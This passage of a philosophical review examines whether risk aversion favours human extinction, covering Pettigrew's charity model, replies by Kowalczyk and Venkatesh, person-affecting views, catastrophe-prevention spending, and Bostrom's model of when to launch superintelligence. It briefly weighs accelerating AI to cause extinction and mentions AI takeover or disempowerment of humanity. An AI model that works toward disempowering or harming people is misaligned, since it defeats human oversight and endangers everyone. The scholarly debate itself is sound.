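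For the same reason, the result depends heavily on the value of the middling future, which Pettigrew never changes on its own. He sets it at 10^11 utiles, equal to only ten excellent years for the present population. If that value is spread over a billion years, each year of life is worth a hundred-millionth of a year in the happy future. The result reverses at k = 1.5 if the middling future is about seven times better, and at k = 2 if it is slightly more than ten times better.

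Those are small changes in a model whose values run up to 10^19. If ten billion people lived for a million years at 1% of the happy future's quality, the total would be 10^14. Extinction would then be the worse option at any reasonable level of risk aversion, unless the long miserable future were far more likely than Pettigrew assumes. At k = 2, the miserable future would need a probability of about 1 in 100,000, the same as the long happy future's.

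Moderate risk aversion can favour extinction on the total view, depending on how likely lasting misery is and how good an ordinary future would be. Pettigrew's figures for both are illustrative guesses.

### Working against misery directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't challenge these figures. In their third reply, they grant that we should be very risk-averse, and even that avoiding a long miserable future is our overriding priority, but they argue that hastening extinction is probably not the best way to avoid it.

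Suppose we could make the long miserable future slightly less likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim that, whatever our attitude to risk, it is better to shift the probability we remove from it to the middling or long happy future than to extinction. Buchak's formula supports this claim. Shifting the probability to extinction or to the middling future raises the chance of avoiding the worst outcome by the same amount, but shifting it to the middling future also raises the chance of getting at least a middling outcome. Since r always increases with probability, the formula gives the shift to the middling future a higher score.

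They suggest working against whatever could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. This also seems more feasible than ending humanity, and it would help people alive now.

The claim about risk attitudes compares equal reductions in the probability of misery, but a donor needs to compare equal amounts of money. If a million dollars spent on hastening extinction reduced that probability far more than a million spent on preventing totalitarianism, a risk-averse donor might still choose to fund hastening extinction. In Pettigrew's model, direct work could be somewhat less effective and still be the better choice, because the Quiet End Foundation also makes the good futures less likely. At k = 1.5, direct work needs to achieve only about 60% of the foundation's reduction for the same money, and at k = 2 about 90%. Nobody has good estimates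 of how much either option would reduce the probability of misery for a given sum.

Direct work may not be so effective. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge that threats such as totalitarianism are hard to eliminate and might return in the long run, whereas extinction is permanent. Safety work could also backfire. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), which contains an early version of Pettigrew's argument, compares AI safety research with experiments that make viruses more dangerous to prepare for them. Researchers who imagine horrific uses of AI might create blueprints for those uses.

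Pettigrew partly anticipated the suggestion to improve the future directly. He points out that if the Happy Future Fund spends some of its money on making any surviving future better, the Quiet End Foundation can do the same. His model makes the middling future n times as likely relative to the miserable one, and the happy future 2n times as likely. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund pulls ahead almost immediately as n rises. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it is still ahead when n is 9.

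Pettigrew infers that longtermists with k = 2 would have to shift their efforts very dramatically towards improving the future. But by n = 10, where the long miserable future is about a tenth as likely as before, the Happy Future Fund is ahead even at k = 2. More importantly, both charities in this test still spend money on changing the chance of extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's proposal amounts to a third charity that spends everything on preventing misery, which Pettigrew doesn't offer his donor.

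### Realistic routes to extinction

Pettigrew stipulates that the Quiet End Foundation works peacefully and painlessly. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that any real organisation could, because most people want children or sex, which makes a voluntary end to humanity very unlikely. They cite Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who admits that his movement would need total compliance and no accidents. Many people also expect that a group with high birth rates would eventually reverse any voluntary decline, though some researchers dispute this.

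That leaves violent or reckless methods. Someone could burn fossil fuels as fast as possible in the hope of catastrophic climate change, build nuclear and biological weapons for a future war between great powers, or speed up the development of advanced AI in the hope that it kills everyone. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that each method would also make a long, miserable future more likely. Survivors of climate change would live in a hotter world without fossil fuels. Wars cause suffering and damage the international cooperation needed to improve the world. Advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone.

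This is an empirical claim, and they offer no estimates. But on Pettigrew's own numbers, the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and lowers the chance of a long miserable future by about 1 in a trillion. Even if its methods created a long miserable future only once for every ten million extinctions they caused, the entire benefit would disappear at any reasonable level of risk aversion.

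Someone who thinks lasting misery is already much more likely than 1 in 10 million can tolerate more side effects from trying to cause extinction, because extinction would then prevent more misery. But the attempt must still be less likely to produce lasting misery than the ordinary course of history is.

Most attempts to hasten extinction would probably fail, and the failed attempts matter most here. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews the possible causes in *Extinction of the Human Species* and finds that extinction would require events that have historically been very improbable or have never happened. A great-power war started to kill everyone would therefore be much more likely to leave survivors in a damaged world than to cause extinction.

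Hastening AI is harder to judge as a way to cause extinction. Many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that challenges to the arguments for this risk could weaken the case for longtermism more broadly. If an AI takeover is unlikely, hastening AI is also a less reliable way to cause extinction. If a takeover is likely, some possible outcomes leave a large population under a permanent dictatorship or a machine with strange goals, as Greaves and MacAskill assume in their discussion of AI. People could lose control of humanity's future and still live comfortably, but a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the cases where they are miserable. The same risk aversion that makes extinction look attractive therefore counts against hastening AI to cause it.

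Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede in a note that an earlier extinction might still be better than a later one if those were the only options, but they claim there are others. So a risk-averse total utilitarian may have to agree with Pettigrew that painless extinction would be preferable, yet have no reason to support any available means of bringing it about.

### Doom twice or once

The last part of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's argument is less helpful to longtermists. Even someone who is pessimistic about the future has reasons to delay extinction, such as giving humanity time to learn how good its future is likely to be, and the chance that it might become able to prevent terrible things elsewhere in the universe. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that risk aversion can undermine the second reason.

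In their deliberately unrealistic example, "Doom Twice or Once?", there is a 30% chance that all civilisations become dystopias and a 70% chance that they all become utopias. Humanity can go extinct now, leaving another civilisation to emerge on a nearby planet. Or it can wait for a technology that would let it stop that civilisation from emerging, and then go extinct. There is a 50% chance that the technology is feasible. A utopian planet is worth 100, a dystopian one −100 and an extinct one 0.

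With r(x) = x², utopia has a weight of 0.7², or 0.49, and dystopia has the remaining 0.51, so the gamble on a single planet is worth −2. Going extinct now is also worth −2, because the other planet still faces the gamble.

If humanity waits, there is a 50% chance that both planets end up extinct, a 35% chance that the other planet becomes a utopia and a 15% chance that it becomes a dystopia. The weight on utopia is now 0.35², or about 0.12, and the weight on dystopia is 1 minus 0.85², or about 0.28. Waiting is worth −15.5, so humanity should go extinct now.

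This is strange, because the gamble on the other planet is supposed to be unacceptable and waiting gives humanity a chance to cancel it. An expected utility maximiser who thought the gamble was bad would always welcome an even chance of replacing it with nothing. But under Buchak's rule, an outcome's weight depends on its rank. Waiting halves the probabilities of both utopia and dystopia, but cuts the weight on utopia to a quarter and the weight on dystopia only to just over half. Mixing a gamble worth −2 with an outcome worth 0 therefore produces something worse than either.

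The effect occurs only for a middle range of attitudes to risk. With risk functions of the form x^k, the single-planet gamble becomes unacceptable when k reaches about 1.94, and waiting is better again when k is above about 3.3. Buchak's suggested limit for reasonable risk aversion corresponds to a k of about 2.6, so people she considers reasonable can fall within this range.

Decision theorists already knew that Buchak's rule can give someone a reason to turn down free information. Buchak defends this by arguing that information sometimes misleads. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say this defence doesn't work here, since waiting for a new option can't mislead anyone. They leave open whether the example is a strong reason to abandon her theory.

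They do use it to separate two motives for extinction. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested that anyone who fully took in all the suffering in the world would annihilate the planet, and other planets like it. A person moved by suffering in this way has a reason to keep humanity going until it can reach those planets, while a person moved by risk aversion may have no such reason.

### Reception

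The paper has drawn little published discussion. A listing of Kowalczyk's work on the open-access archive PhilArchive, *Results for 'Kacper Bartczak'*, showed one citation of the paper. The archive's record of Pettigrew's article showed 1,511 downloads, though downloads don't measure published replies.

Pettigrew does not appear to have published a reply. The two articles came out one after the other in the same issue of *The Monist*, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh thank him for his comments on theirs.

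## Reasons to prevent extinction without the total view

Pettigrew, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue about extinction on the total view, on which almost everything at stake is in future lives. Someone who sees no value in extra happy lives can ignore most of those stakes, but extinction would still kill about eight billion people. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) considers what follows if we have no duty to create happy people.

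### The Asymmetry

Suppose we can create additional people without affecting anyone else. According to the Asymmetry, we ought not to create them if their lives would certainly be bad, and we may create them but don't have to if their lives would certainly be good. The usual reason given is that a person with a bad life can complain about being created, whereas if we don't create a happy person, nobody exists to complain.

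This principle doesn't cover cases where good lives come mixed with bad ones, or where existing people have to make sacrifices. In a talk on the paper, Thomas works through several such cases, in which Adam stands for the present generation and Eve, Cain and Abel are people who might exist later.

In one case, Adam has a good life at level 10 whatever we do. We can leave him alone in the world, or create Eve and Cain with good lives and Abel with a slightly bad one, at −1. Only Abel would have a complaint. If only complaints mattered, we ought to create nobody. By the same reasoning, we should welcome extinction, since any long future will contain some bad lives. Thomas doesn't find this compelling. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that require an action and reasons that merely justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require us to create them,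 but they might justify a choice that also creates Abel.

In another case, all three newcomers have good lives, but creating them lowers Adam's welfare from 10 to 9. On a hard view, we ought not to create them, because creating good lives can't justify making someone who exists anyway worse off. On a soft view, we may choose either option.

Wide and narrow views differ on the non-identity problem. Suppose three future people will exist whatever we do, but at some cost to Adam we can bring about three different people with better lives instead. On a narrow view, we ought to spare Adam because only he could complain, while on a wide view we ought to choose the better lives even though they belong to different people.

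### Adding up the effects

Thomas then sketches a "wide, hard" view, which he thinks is probably the most popular type. To compare two options, we add up three quantities:

1. The difference in total welfare for people who exist in both options.
2. The difference in total welfare for contingent people, who exist in only one of the options, counting equal numbers from each.
3. The total welfare of any excess people in the larger option, but only if it is negative.

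If one option has 1,000 contingent people and the other has 600, the excess is 400 people. No particular individuals make up this excess, so we can assign it a proportional 40% of the larger group's total welfare.

As an invented example, suppose ten people exist now. Each has a life worth 5 if humanity soon goes extinct and 10 if it survives. Survival also brings 1,000 future people. Extinction brings none, so all 1,000 are excess people and the second quantity is zero. The table shows how much better survival is than extinction.

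| Lives of the 1,000 future people | Effect on existing people | Counted for excess people | Wide, hard view | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 10 | +50 | 0 | +50 | +10,050 |
| 900 at 10 and 100 at −20 | +50 | 0 | +50 | +7,050 |
| All at −1 | +50 | −1,000 | −950 | −950 |

In the middle row, the good lives cancel out the bad ones but add no value beyond that. So the wide, hard view doesn't imply that humanity should go extinct merely because some future people will suffer.

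In the first two rows, the reason to survive comes entirely from the ten people already alive. If they would instead be slightly better off without descendants, at 11 each rather than 10, the wide, hard view implies that they ought to let humanity end, however happy the next thousand people would have been. Many readers will find this hard to accept. A soft view avoids this implication by permitting either choice. Thomas's working paper has more on hard versions than the published article does.

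### When the future is uncertain

Real decisions about extinction involve risk, and Thomas says that earlier theories of the Asymmetry offered almost no guidance about risk. One obstacle is that the Asymmetry can imply that we ought to choose A over B and B over C, but not A over C. Expected utility theory assumes that this can't happen. Thomas suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, where majority preferences can also run in a circle. In his talk, he avoids the problem by considering only two options at a time.

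He proposes three principles for such choices. They concern pairs of results, meaning what a person would get under each of the two options if events turned out a certain way.

- **Personwise Supervenience:** for each person, only the probability of each pair matters, not which events produce it.
- **Statewise Supervenience:** once we fix how events turn out, only the number of people who get each pair matters, not who they are.
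- **Scale Invariance:** adding copies of everyone, with the same interests, makes no difference.

Thomas proves that if someone accepts all three principles, their view of what we ought to do when outcomes are certain determines what we ought to do in every risky choice. For example, someone who maximises total welfare under certainty must maximise expected total welfare under risk.

This rules out Pettigrew's combination of the total view with risk aversion. In his example of Asa and Bea, he favours the gamble because exactly one of them is sure to win. Suppose instead that they win or lose together, with an even chance of each. The total is then 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5 under Buchak's rule at k = 2, so the safe total of 4 is better. If each of them also had an even chance of winning in the original gamble, each faces the same chances in both versions. Personwise Supervenience then requires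 the same choice in both, but Pettigrew's method favours the gamble in the original and the safe option in the new version. A risk-averse longtermist can reject the principle, and Thomas's talk leaves most of the principle's defence for the paper.

Applying the theorem to the wide, hard view changes the three quantities only by replacing numbers of people and total welfare with their expected values. In Pettigrew's model of the two charities, the long happy future contributes 10^14 utiles in expectation and the long miserable one subtracts only 10^12, so future people have positive expected welfare. Each charity changes how likely these people are to exist but not how well off they are on average, so its effect on them counts neither for nor against the charity. The choice between the charities then depends only on the interests of people alive today, which presumably favour preventing extinction.

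This result depends on the future being good in expectation. Suppose the 1,000 future people in the invented example have a 60% chance of all living at 10 and a 40% chance of all living at −10. Their expected total is +2,000, which counts for nothing. If we swap the probabilities, the expected total is −2,000, and all of it counts against survival. This view can therefore give us an enormous reason for extinction if we expect the future to be bad, but no reason against extinction if we expect it to be good.

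Improving the future is different from extending it. Suppose 1,000 people will live at −1 unless we give up 10 units of present welfare, in which case a different 1,000 people will live at 5. On the wide, hard view, the change is worth 6,000 to future people, far more than the 10 we lose. Even a narrow view is likely to favour it, because the people at −1 would have complaints that outweigh our loss. Thomas concludes that a great many views support sacrifices by the present generation to make bad future lives fewer and less severe. Greaves and MacAskill rely on a similar point in their reply to critics of the total view.

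### A dilemma about Amy and Bobby

Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) that no person-affecting view is acceptable. Suppose we can create either Amy at welfare level 1 or Bobby at level 100. Narrow views permit either choice, but they face a problem if we can also create both at level 10. Creating only Amy then seems wrong because she could be better off alongside Bobby, and creating both seems wrong because Bobby could have had 100. If only creating Bobby at 100 is permissible, then adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone. Wide views require us to create Bobby in the original choice, but they face a different problem, which Thornley illustrates with two levers in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024). One lever creates Amy and the other prevents Bobby from being created. Each pull seems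 permissible if we can pull the levers separately, but pulling both is wrong if someone has tied them together, and it is odd that tying them would make this difference.

A defender of wide views could say that pulling both levers is wrong in either case. Thornley replies that whether you may have a child would then depend on children you had, or chose not to have, decades earlier. If he is right, we have a reason to create happy people, and so an additional reason to prevent extinction. But the strength of that reason depends on which theory replaces the person-affecting one.

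### What present people should pay

Thornley has also argued that governments don't need to settle any of this. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis and find that the United States government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

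Their proposed programme includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, at about $2.2 million each. If we count only the 80% of saved life-years that would go to Americans already alive, the cost per life is closer to $2.8 million.

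American agencies compare such costs with the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, in a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest figure, assume that all the benefits arrive at the end of the decade and discount them by 7% a year. On these assumptions the benefits are worth $646 billion, or $517 billion counting only Americans already alive, and both figures exceed the programme's cost. With the main figure, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

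The size of the risk reduction is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and they find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even for Americans already alive if it cuts the risk by about 0.077 percentage points, which is only 4% of the risk they start from. But if the risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove about 40% of it to break even.

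The budget includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance and about $300 billion for pandemic prevention. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000, so it could be worthwhile even if Ord's 10% estimate is much too high. The estimates of AI risk that Shulman and Thornley cite date from 2020 to 2022, so they are a poor guide to the risk over the coming decade.

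### A limited role for longtermism

None of this commits Shulman and Thornley to rejecting longtermism. Thornley has defended strong longtermism with Greaves and MacAskill in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. His chapter with Shulman is about what a democratic government can base policy on.

Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument proves too much. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters wouldn't accept this, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists have moral reasons to respect voters' preferences.

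They also claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test, and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. For example, if the risk from engineered pathogens is 1% and either of two measures would halve it, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25. The claim is plausible, though they don't estimate the total risk that would remain under either policy.

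Longtermism still has a role where a project does little for people alive now. The main example is a refuge from which a small group could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Longtermists may try to persuade their fellow citizens to care about such projects, and the government can then take into account what people are willing to pay for them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion annually. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists shouldn't push governments to spend more than citizens would support.

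### Longer lives as a reason to accept the risk

Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people alive today of cures. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, treats this as the main drawback of caution. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence aligned with our aims might cure disease and ageing.

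In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone's annual risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the original 40, the limit is 33%.

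Risk aversion lowers these limits, because here the worst outcome is death rather than a long miserable future. If we treat the life expectancies as guaranteed and apply Buchak's rule with k = 2, the limits fall to about 83% and 18%. Discounting also lowers the 97% limit, to about 44% if each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before.

In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research continues. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under his basic formula, it is then best to wait about nine years and launch when the risk is about 19%. After that, the gain in safety from another year of waiting is too small to justify the deaths during that year. With additional assumptions, he often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He says the models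 don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

Extinction has no special importance in these calculations. Bostrom notes that the risk could also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance of killing everyone then counts the same as certainly killing 97% of people, although only the second would leave survivors who could rebuild.

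In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out consent and much of what living people care about. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He adds that many people care about future generations, which Bostrom's calculations exclude. He sees Bostrom's disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for reckless conclusions.

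The stronger people's concern for future generations, the more it lowers Bostrom's 97% limit. Suppose humanity would survive without superintelligence. If each person values that survival as much as 40 extra years of their own life, the limit falls to about 94%. If they value it as much as 1,400 extra years, it falls to about 49%. The point about consent is harder to address by raising a number in the formula. It resembles Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's explanation of why the hiking leader should turn back. But a delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, particularly the old and the sick, who have the most to gain from an early launch.

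### Safety spending and delay

Shulman and Thornley reach different conclusions from Bostrom, but both arguments count the interests of living people and imply that those people would benefit from lower risk. If a successful launch would give everyone 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, raising the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points adds about 1.4 years to each person's life expectancy. Shulman and Thornley assume ordinary lifespans, so a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe adds only about nine days per American. Safety research that causes no delay is therefore far more valuable under Bostrom's assumptions.

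They differ on the main downside of caution. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs money, and they compare that cost with what people pay to avoid small risks of death. For Bostrom, the main downside is that people die who might otherwise have lived to see the cure. In his basic model, when the risk of catastrophe is 10%, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by about 2.2 percentage points. Without the expected gain in lifespan, people alive today would have much less to lose by waiting, and a far smaller improvement in safety could justify the delay.
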